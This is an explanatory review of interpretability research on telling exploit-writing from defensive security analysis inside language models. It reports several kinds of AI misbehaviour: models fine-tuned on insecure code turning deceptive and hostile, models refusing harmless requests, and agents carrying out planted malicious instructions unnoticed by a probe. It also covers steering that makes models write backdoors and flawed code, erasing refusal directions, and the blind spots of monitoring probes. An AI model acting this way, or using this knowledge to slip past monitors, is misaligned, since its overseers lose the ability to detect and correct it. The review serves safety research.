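# Can interpretability distinguish exploit-writing from defensive analysis within a language model?

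## What would have to differ inside the model

Attackers and defenders in computer security use much the same techniques, and both now give some of their work to large language models. Suppose someone gives a model a program's source code and the public description of a known flaw in it, then asks for an input that triggers the flaw. A maintainer could send this request to confirm the bug before fixing it, and an intruder could send it as a step towards breaking into machines that still run the flawed version. A company that offers the model would want to help the maintainer and refuse the intruder, but the wording of the request reveals very little about which of them sent it.

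A safeguard could also use interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute between input and output. A model processes a request by computing many intermediate numbers, which researchers can record. If those numbers differed between writing an exploit and analysing a flaw for a defender, the safeguard could act on the difference before the answer reached anyone. But the numbers could differ in several ways, and good evidence for one kind of difference may be poor evidence for another.

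### Activity, stated purpose and actual intent

The activity is the kind of output a request calls for, such as an explanation, a patch, or a working exploit. The stated purpose is the reason given in the text for the request, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test (an attack that a system's owner commissions to find its weak points). The actual intent is what the person will do with the answer, whether or not the text shows it.

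*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026), a benchmark of 430 security tasks, divides the activity into stages. Security analysis explains a flaw, its cause and the component it affects. A proof of concept is a minimal input or procedure that triggers the flaw to show that it is real. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve an offensive result, such as unauthorised access. The paper follows a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP through these stages. The analysis traces the flaw to careless error handling, which lets the program write outside its proper memory. The proof of concept makes PHP crash under a tool that detects memory errors, and a public exploit gives the attacker a command line on the server.

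Even the activity of exploit-writing has no sharp boundary. Some proofs of concept leave an attacker with nearly all the work still to do, while others are effectively exploits. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate each proof-of-concept request on a four-step scale of how far it would get an attacker. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request fell in the safer or riskier half of the scale. A detector trained on such labels can't be much more reliable than the labels themselves.

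Suppose a detector identifies requests for exploits without error, and 90 of every 100 such requests come from authorised testers. If we used it to detect malice, 90 of every 100 requests it flagged would be false positives, and it would miss an intruder who asked only for an explanation and could do the rest alone. The way people build test sets makes this easy to overlook. If every exploit request in a test set is labelled "attacker" and every request for an explanation is labelled "defender", the detector will score perfectly on both exploit-writing and malice, and the result won't show which one it detects.

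A stated purpose doesn't establish whether a user is a tester or an intruder, since either can type the same sentence. When two people send identical text, the model computes identical activations, so no reading of them could tell the two people apart. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI observed that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of responsible patching or of preparing an attack. Because of this kind of ambiguity, it began a pilot scheme that ties access to its more capable security tools to the user's identity, which is evidence from outside the conversation that the activations lack.

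### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the main channel through the layers, the "residual stream", as a kind of shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to, with most of what earlier layers wrote still available to later ones. In Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 40 layers, each list holds 2,048 numbers. A 500-token request produces 20,000 lists, or about 41 million numbers.

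A linear probe is a small classifier that reduces such a list to one score. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the probe flags the request if p exceeds a threshold τ. For example, suppose an activation has just three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = 0.2. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0, so p = σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. The probe flags the request if τ is 0.5 but not if τ is 0.9.

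Researchers find the weights by collecting labeled requests, running the model on them, recording the activations at some layer, and adjusting w and b until the scores fit the labels as well as they can. The language model itself does not change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested several probe designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest averages the weighted sum over all the tokens of a prompt. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. Having a second language model read every request might double the cost of running the system. They chose the cyber domain partly because harmful prompts there are hard to distinguish from common and valuable defensive ones, which look very much like them.

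The labels used to train a probe only loosely determine what it detects. Training finds whatever direction separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the property the researchers had in mind. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they give words random labels and train a probe on those. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones shows little about the concept.

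### Sparse features and steering

Probes need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse features come from the opposite procedure. Researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all zero for any given token. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained autoencoders of this kind on the Qwen model above. In the middle layers, the dictionary had 16,384 directions, and each token could use at most 64 of them. Researchers then look at the passages on which a direction is active and give it a name, such as "memory errors in C code". The name is a hypothesis and can be wrong in the same way as a probe's label. Researchers can also find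 sparse units without autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary neurons in the layers between a model's attention layers give an equally sparse description.

Steering lets researchers intervene in the model instead of only observing it, as they do with probes and sparse features. While the model runs, they add a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h and see how this affects the output.

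h′ = h + αv

A common way to obtain v is to average the activations for one behaviour and subtract the average for its opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this method. The weights of a trained probe can also serve as v, so steering can test the probe. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction repeatedly changes the behaviour, that direction has some causal influence on it.

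### Readable information and used information

The test is necessary because a probe can succeed by detecting information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. For example, the activations may encode whether a prompt concerns attack or defence just because the model has read the words, even if it writes the same code in either case.

In Yap's experiments, two probes predicted their labels about equally well but had very different effects when used for steering. He trained both using the same autoencoder at the same layer, one for a model's tendency to use tools and the other for its attitude to risk. Their R² values (the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for) were 0.792 and 0.795. Steering along the tool-use direction at the highest strength tested raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26. Steering along the risk direction only made the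 model do less, at every strength tested.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes truth from falsehood in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the sparse features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output the most, but flipped the answer on only about 6% of statements, compared with 1% for random features. The study covers one probe in one model, but the order of the results held in five repetitions on resampled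 data. It suggests that much of what a probe detects can have little effect on the model's answer.

Strong steering can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a published sparse feature that responds to names a small Gemma model does not know. Steering with it in the published way raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature, at the name alone, to a high value from its range on ordinary text, the share rose by 1.5 points, within measurement error. Setting it at the same place to the far higher value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points. The method can detect a real effect, since setting a direction for refusing instructions to an ordinary value raised refusals by 29 points. Steering therefore shows that a direction can control a behaviour.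 To show that the model relies on that direction in normal operation, researchers have to stay within normal values, or remove the information and see whether the behaviour disappears.

A safeguard that only monitors the model can rely on information the model never uses, provided that information correlates with harm in the traffic it will monitor. The claim that the model itself treats exploit-writing and defensive analysis differently requires evidence that changing the internal signal changes what the model does. A signal that plays no part in the model's answer could also fail in practice if it tracks a habit of phrasing that happened to mark the harmful examples in the training set, since users can change their phrasing without changing what they ask for.

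### Measuring the errors

A probe gives each request a score, and the detector flags requests that score above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The invented scores below, for two detectors on the same 100 harmless and 10 harmful requests, show how much the choice of threshold can change these rates.

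| Score | Detector A: harmless | Detector A: harmful | Detector B: harmless | Detector B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 54 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Researchers most often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 10 harmful and 100 harmless requests, there are 1,000 pairs to compare. In detector A, eight harmful requests each outscore 99 harmless ones and the other two each outscore 54, which makes 792 + 108 = 900 pairs and an AUROC of 0.90. In detector B, each of the ten harmful requests outscores 90 harmless ones, which also makes 900 pairs and an AUROC of 0.90.

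At a threshold of 0.92, each detector flags exactly one harmless request, a false positive rate of 1%. Detector A catches eight of the ten harmful requests, so its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 80% and its false negative rate is 20%. Detector B catches none. At a threshold of 0.55, detector B catches all ten but also flags ten harmless requests, while detector A still catches eight and flags one. An operator who could tolerate a false positive rate of 10% would have reason to prefer B, but B would be useless to one who could not.

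Operators of language models can rarely tolerate a high false positive rate, because most of their traffic is harmless. Among 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests, detector B at the lower threshold would flag 10,000 harmless ones. Even detector A at the strict threshold would flag 1,000 harmless requests to catch 80 harmful ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on the proportion of harmful requests. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, counts that as an advantage, and it is one for comparing models with different error rates. But whether a safeguard is practical depends on how many of its alarms are false, which AUROC leaves out. Some work on harmful requests, including *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), therefore computes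 the area under the curve only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

On real data, too, detectors can rank cases well but miss many of those they should catch. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) compared three detectors of high-stakes prompts, one using the words, one using activations and one using both. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.940, 0.945 and 0.957, but at thresholds meant to keep false alarms under 5%, they caught 38%, 50% and 64% of the high-stakes prompts. The thresholds turned out stricter than planned, especially for the word-based detector, which explains some of its low catch rate. Stricter thresholds don't explain why the combined detector caught more than the activation-based one, because it also raised fewer false alarms. In a separate test on agents that had read a planted malicious instruction, one probe reached an AUROC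 of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

Establishing a strict threshold also takes many examples. By Gao's formula, a researcher needs at least 59 independent harmless examples not used in training to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is under 5%. For a rate under 1%, the number rises to 299, so the hundred invented requests above would be too few to support the threshold they illustrate. Security work also seldom consists of a single request. If a detector checks each step of a task separately and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks with ten independent steps. At 1% per step, it will still interrupt nearly 10% of them.

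## 2024 to 2025: First internal signals for risky and vulnerable code

Early work on how language models represent security tested much easier distinctions than the one between exploit-writing and defensive analysis. In 2024, a participant in an AI safety course trained linear probes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, to separate descriptions of risky situations from descriptions of safe ones. In one pair, a fitness app tracks its users' steps, and in the riskier version it requests access to their contacts.

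At four layers the probes reached an F1 score above 0.85, and at some layers their AUROC exceeded 0.96. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged scenarios that really are risky, with recall R, the share of risky scenarios that the probe flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These figures came from one of the best runs after some tuning of the training settings. With larger training batches, the AUROC hardly rose above 0.85. Forcing some single neurons that the probes weighted heavily made words such as "Virus" and "Attack" more likely to come next, although other heavily weighted neurons promoted the names of people and cities.

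The probes sorted scenarios by how much risk they described, not by who was asking or why. A defender's report of a break-in and an intruder's plan for one both describe high-risk situations, so a perfect probe would flag both. A probe might also do this task by reacting to alarming words, a possibility that later studies of probes tested directly.

### Unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic looked for sparse features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained autoencoders on the model's middle layer, and the largest had a dictionary of about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Three of the features they examined concerned code safety. One was active on security vulnerabilities, one on bugs and error messages, and one on discussions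 of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

The researchers found most features by looking at which ones became active on a handful of prompts. To find the unsafe-code feature, they fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and searched for features that distinguished the two groups. The autoencoder had learned this feature without labels, but the researchers selected it because it matched their labels of secure and vulnerable code.

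They then steered the model by holding each feature at a fixed value. The model normally completed a short C program correctly. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its highest observed value, it wrote code that allocated one byte too few for the text being copied, causing a buffer overflow, and never freed the memory. Raising the backdoor feature made the model write a backdoor, with a variable name that identified it as one. Raising the code-error feature made the model produce an error message for a program that had no error, and setting it far below zero made the model give the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

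These are single demonstrations at feature strengths the model doesn't reach by itself. Templeton and colleagues noted that they typically had to set a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results. As with the Gemma feature that Che and Li re-examined, such results don't show how much the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues also said they had not shown any of their features to be useful for safety.

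### Flaw, topic or malice

The unsafe-code feature activated on programs with security flaws, abstract discussion of security flaws, and photographs of people bypassing security measures. These examples suggest a feature for the topic of breached security more than a detector of flaws, because it can activate on text and images that contain no flawed code. The dictionaries also held features for narrower parts of that topic, such as the word "vulnerability" in security writing and descriptions of phishing, so a request about security would probably activate several features at once.

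The researchers tested whether the code-error feature was a general detector of typing errors. It activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English street directions, which rules out that interpretation. A similar test for malice would keep the code the same and change only the reason for wanting it. The evidence for the unsafe-code feature consists of the material that activates it and the steering demonstration, and neither varies the reason.

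A feature for flawed code may also be a poor proxy for malice. Most security flaws are honest mistakes, and a developer may paste in a flawed program only to have it reviewed. An exploit may be careful code that has no flaw itself but takes advantage of one in someone else's program. A detector built on this feature could therefore flag the developer's program and miss the exploit.

Even the flaw itself was hard to read from activations. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on vulnerable C programs paired with their repaired versions. Probes trained to identify which of two types of flaw a vulnerable program contained reached a median AUROC of 0.877, but probes trained to distinguish vulnerable programs from repaired ones reached 0.648 at best. The first task is largely about subject matter, because code that builds a database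 query looks unlike code that manages memory. The second task compares programs with nearly the same subject, so the difference between them is mostly the flaw.

The same activations did much better when the researchers compared the two members of a pair. They averaged the activations of the vulnerable programs and of the repaired ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction d, and checked in new pairs whether the vulnerable version v lay further along it than the repaired version s:

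(v − s) · d > 0

This held for 87% to 88% of pairs through most of the layers, where guessing would give 50%. Both results can be true because programs differ from each other along d much more than a flawed program differs from its repaired version. Suppose that repairing one program lowers its position along d from 5.1 to 5.0, and repairing another lowers it from 2.1 to 2.0. Both pairs are in the right order, but no threshold separates flawed from repaired, because the first program after repair is still far above the second before repair. Melo and colleagues also point out that the direction may partly reflect general signs that someone has edited the code. They couldn't separate these signs from the flaw because they lacked comparable data on harmless edits.

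Probes do better when each targets a narrower set of flaws. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) trained separate probes for five types of flaw and reached 71% to 87% accuracy on each. The best layer was between the ninth and the eleventh for four of the types and was the last layer for the fifth. A year earlier, *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) had used such probes to correct a model while it writes a program. One probe for each type of flaw checks whether the activations are heading towards that flaw, and if so the method adds a correction that pushes them towards secure code. This is a sensible use of a signal for flaws because the correction helps whoever asked for the program, and the method doesn't need to determine their intent.

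### The same insecure code with a stated reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, an experiment that held the code fixed while changing the reason for it. They fine-tuned models including GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing models further on a narrow set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the main set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

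The fine-tuned models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and harmful medical advice. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment* two control sets that showed what the effect depended on. The rates for the insecure set come from Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

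| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | 20% on 8 selected questions, 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code as in the first set | No broad misalignment |

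The 6% is the better estimate of how often the effect appears, because it comes from the 48 questions the researchers fixed beforehand rather than the eight they selected. Since the code in the answers is identical in the first and third sets, the difference in their effects must come from the text of the requests.

In the insecure set, a user asks for working code and receives sabotaged code, while in the educational set, a user asks for flawed code and receives it. Neither set has a user who wants flawed code to attack someone. The comparison is therefore between an assistant that deceives its user and one that does what the user asked, and it doesn't prove that models can tell a user's good purposes from bad ones. Betley and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that the educational answers make sense without malicious intent on the assistant's part. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026),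 a later replication on GPT-4o, is consistent with this explanation. It found that training on the insecure set raised deception by 23.1 percentage points, the largest rise among its six tests, compared with 13.4 points on a general test of alignment.

The content of the stated reason seems to matter, not just the presence of extra words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to every example in the insecure set. When the instruction described a model whose code often has a subtle error, the later misalignment largely disappeared. A similar instruction that didn't mention the error had no such effect. They argue that the educational requests work the same way, by accounting in advance for the flaws in the answers.

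Later experiments found misalignment in the educational control too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set seven times with different random seeds. Misalignment on the standard questions was near zero, as in the original experiment. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, the average rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, then, a benign reason during training tied the bad behaviour to requests that offer a similar reason, rather than preventing it. This would be a problem in a model for security work, where honest users give such reasons for their requests.

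Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and did not find the original pattern. After 375 training steps, models trained on the insecure set gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational set did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The model may be too small to show the difference, since all the rates are low, but the educational control doesn't give the same result in every experiment.

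### From a training effect back to activations

The experiment measured behaviour after training, and only indirectly concerns what a model computes when it reads a request. Fine-tuning adjusts a model so as to reduce a loss, which for an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … to a request r is

L = −log p(y₁ | r) − log p(y₂ | r, y₁) − …

where p is the probability the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. A changed request changes these probabilities, and with them the adjustments. If two sets with the same answers produce differently behaved models, the model's computations on the answers must have depended on the requests. But this much was never in doubt, since different text always produces somewhat different activations. The result doesn't identify a direction that stands for legitimate purpose, or a layer where one could read it, and an effect that builds up over 6,000 examples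 could come from a difference too faint to detect in any one of them.

Another explanation of the result requires the model only to predict that people who ask for insecure code tend to get it, without any internal record of malice. For each token, training raises the score of the correct choice in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that choice. Suppose the model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 0.2 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request for flawed code. The increase is then proportional to 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which a request that makes the flaw less surprising leaves less for training to change, and so less that can spread to other behaviour.

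Nadaf came closer to the activations by examining the first training step, before the model had changed. He calculated how far that step would shift the model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. The insecure set would cause a larger shift than the educational set in 69% of the groups, although both contained identical code. The average difference was only about 7% of the shift that the two sets had in common, and by a related measure ordinary chat data would shift the model in the same direction more than insecure code would. This is evidence that the stated reason affects how the model processes the same code, but that the effect is small compared with the other influences on that processing.

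Much larger separations appear after training. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in four models fine-tuned on insecure code, a single direction at the last layer separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy. The same training on secure code gave a direction that did no better than chance. But such a direction detects the effect of a particular kind of training, and a safeguard that screens requests to an unaltered model would have no such effect to detect.

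### Persona features

If training on flawed code makes a model hostile in general, something inside it presumably connects the two. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this connection using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on insecure code and on several kinds of bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most. They then steered the model with each of these in turn. Ten stood out because adding any one of them to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers, without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

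The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because this makes those answers more probable. On this account, the model also takes on those characters' other behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code can have the same effect, but it caused less misalignment than any of the sets of bad advice.

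The increase in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the study. It could also give early warning, because in mixtures of secure and insecure code, the feature had already risen noticeably when 5% of the examples were insecure, while mild misalignment appeared in the answers at 75%. Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. After they trained the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned, due to one ambiguous case.

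Similar features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering with single features. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the features that caused misalignment, and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination.

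These are among the best-supported causal results of the period, but they concern the persona the model adopts when it answers. The perfect separation was between models, each judged by its average activity over 44 prompts, not between individual requests. The toxic persona feature does respond to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a role, but an attacker doesn't need one if a polite technical request works.

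Nadaf also measured activations directly, in a way that shows what a closer test might look like. He had the Qwen model write a response, then fed the identical response back to it twice, once after a text that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a text that described the same speaker as careful. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the activations over it came from the description. The differences followed similar directions in four unrelated subjects, including code. Adding them to the untouched model raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while a random addition of the same size had no effect. However, the texts again described the speaker, and the same design would bear on attackers and defenders only if they described the person making the request.

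## 2024 to 2026: Recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

The experiments on insecure code mostly concern what a model writes, but a safeguard has to judge what a user asks for. For requests, the internal signal researchers have studied most is refusal. Companies train chat models to decline some requests, which gives researchers a visible behaviour to trace back to the activations.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in activation space, now usually called the refusal direction, that controlled whether the model refused. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. This is stronger causal evidence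 than most steering results offer, because both removing and adding the direction changed the behaviour. Part of the mechanism remains unexplained, as Barez and colleagues point out in their survey.

The finding shows very little about intent. The direction comes from comparing a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The model refuses most of the harmful ones and answers most of the harmless ones, so the comparison can't separate harm from refusal. Erasing the direction shows that it leads to refusal, but not what in the request activated it, which could be the topic, an alarming word or the kind of output requested.

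If a maintainer and an intruder both ask for a working exploit, the refusal direction only predicts whether the model will refuse each request, which the operator would learn anyway from reading the answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat model's prompt template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark where it ends and the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activation at the last token of the instruction with that at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has access to the full instruction at both tokens.

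One study sorted instructions into four groups, by whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. The harmful instructions the model refused and the harmless ones it accepted formed two reference clusters. The study then checked which cluster the model's mistakes (harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused) were closer to.

| The model's mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
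|---|---|---|
| It accepts a harmful instruction | Refused harmful instructions | Accepted harmless instructions |
| It refuses a harmless instruction | Accepted harmless instructions | Refused harmful instructions |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by harmfulness, whatever the model goes on to do, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model will refuse.

Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction as a harmfulness direction. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements on Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. The cosine of two directions a and b is

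cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so these two were nearly perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless instructions, so these refusals couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the directions should lead to opposite answers. After the user's request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

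When a request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer on whether it could cause harm from "Certainly" to "No". A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the paper objected that "No" answers the question here and is not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making words that express refusal more likely. This supports their main claim that recognising harm and refusing are separate signals, since making words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely is different from changing the model's judgement of harm.

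How separate the signals are also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the harm and refusal directions at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most alike around layer 12, where they lay along a single shared axis, and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families. A probe for harm in the middle layers of such a model may therefore also pick up the refusal signal.

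*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined OLMo 3, a model whose developer also publishes versions saved during training. The directions for moral content had settled by the end of the initial training on text, and later training turned them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction found by the same method before the model learned to refuse, so most of the refusal signal was added later.

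Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs to see which parts affected refusal. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping the whole set of moral directions, though swapping the whole set changed the model's moral judgements more. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. In OLMo 3, then, a harm signal contributes to refusal but is far from determining it. This may not hold for other models, since refusal in a Llama model did respond to broader moral content.

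### One refusal direction or several

If refusal always ran along one direction, a refused defender and a refused attacker would look the same on it. Later work found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

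r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. Every direction in such a cone controls refusal, so the one that Arditi and colleagues found in each model is one of many.

Two perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. Each layer computes new values from earlier ones, so a change along one direction can alter the activation along the other in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, which two directions pass only if intervening on one leaves the other unchanged across the layers. Several refusal directions passed, which is good evidence that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

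Other researchers asked whether these mechanisms correspond to different reasons for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. The groups included hate speech and help with crimes, but also incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

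Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals rose for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. Erasing a direction was more selective. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

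Two other studies found different directions for different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that, in Gemma 2, the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself were about 75 degrees apart. Erasing either direction selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports distinct directions for declining because an answer is unknown and declining because it is unsafe. Steering along these directions changed the reason the model gave.

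These results raise the possibility that mistaken refusals of harmless requests are represented differently inside the model from correct refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B, using harmless tasks such as translating a sentence with alarming content or decoding a simple cipher. The direction of mistaken refusals varied by task and, on average, overlapped only partly with the main refusal direction (cosine 0.41 at layer 17). Steering fitted to each task removed the mistaken refusals and disturbed correct ones less than steering along the general direction did.

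A probe also distinguished mistaken refusals from correct ones almost perfectly, starting at the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets and used different words. The steering result is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal are partly separable. But mistakenly refusing a translator is an easier case than mistakenly refusing a security tester, because translating an alarming sentence is different from doing what it describes, while a tester who asks for an exploit wants the same output as an intruder.

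### A harm signal in twelve models

If recognition and refusal are separate, a harm signal should survive in a model that no longer refuses. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026) tested this on 12 models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family included a base model trained only to continue text, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version from which other people had removed the refusal direction. These models had only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, but the paper also tested Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion.

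For each model he used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction. The simpler of his two main methods takes the difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|

A new prompt with activation x then receives the score w·x. The other method starts from this direction and adjusts it to rank the examples better. AUROC can't guide small adjustments, because it changes only in jumps, so Llorente-Saguer maximised a smooth substitute,

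U(w) = average over all pairs of σ(w·(x_harmful − x_harmless))

where σ is the same sigmoid function that a linear probe uses. The adjusted direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.982, with a range from 0.970 to 0.991 across the 12 models.

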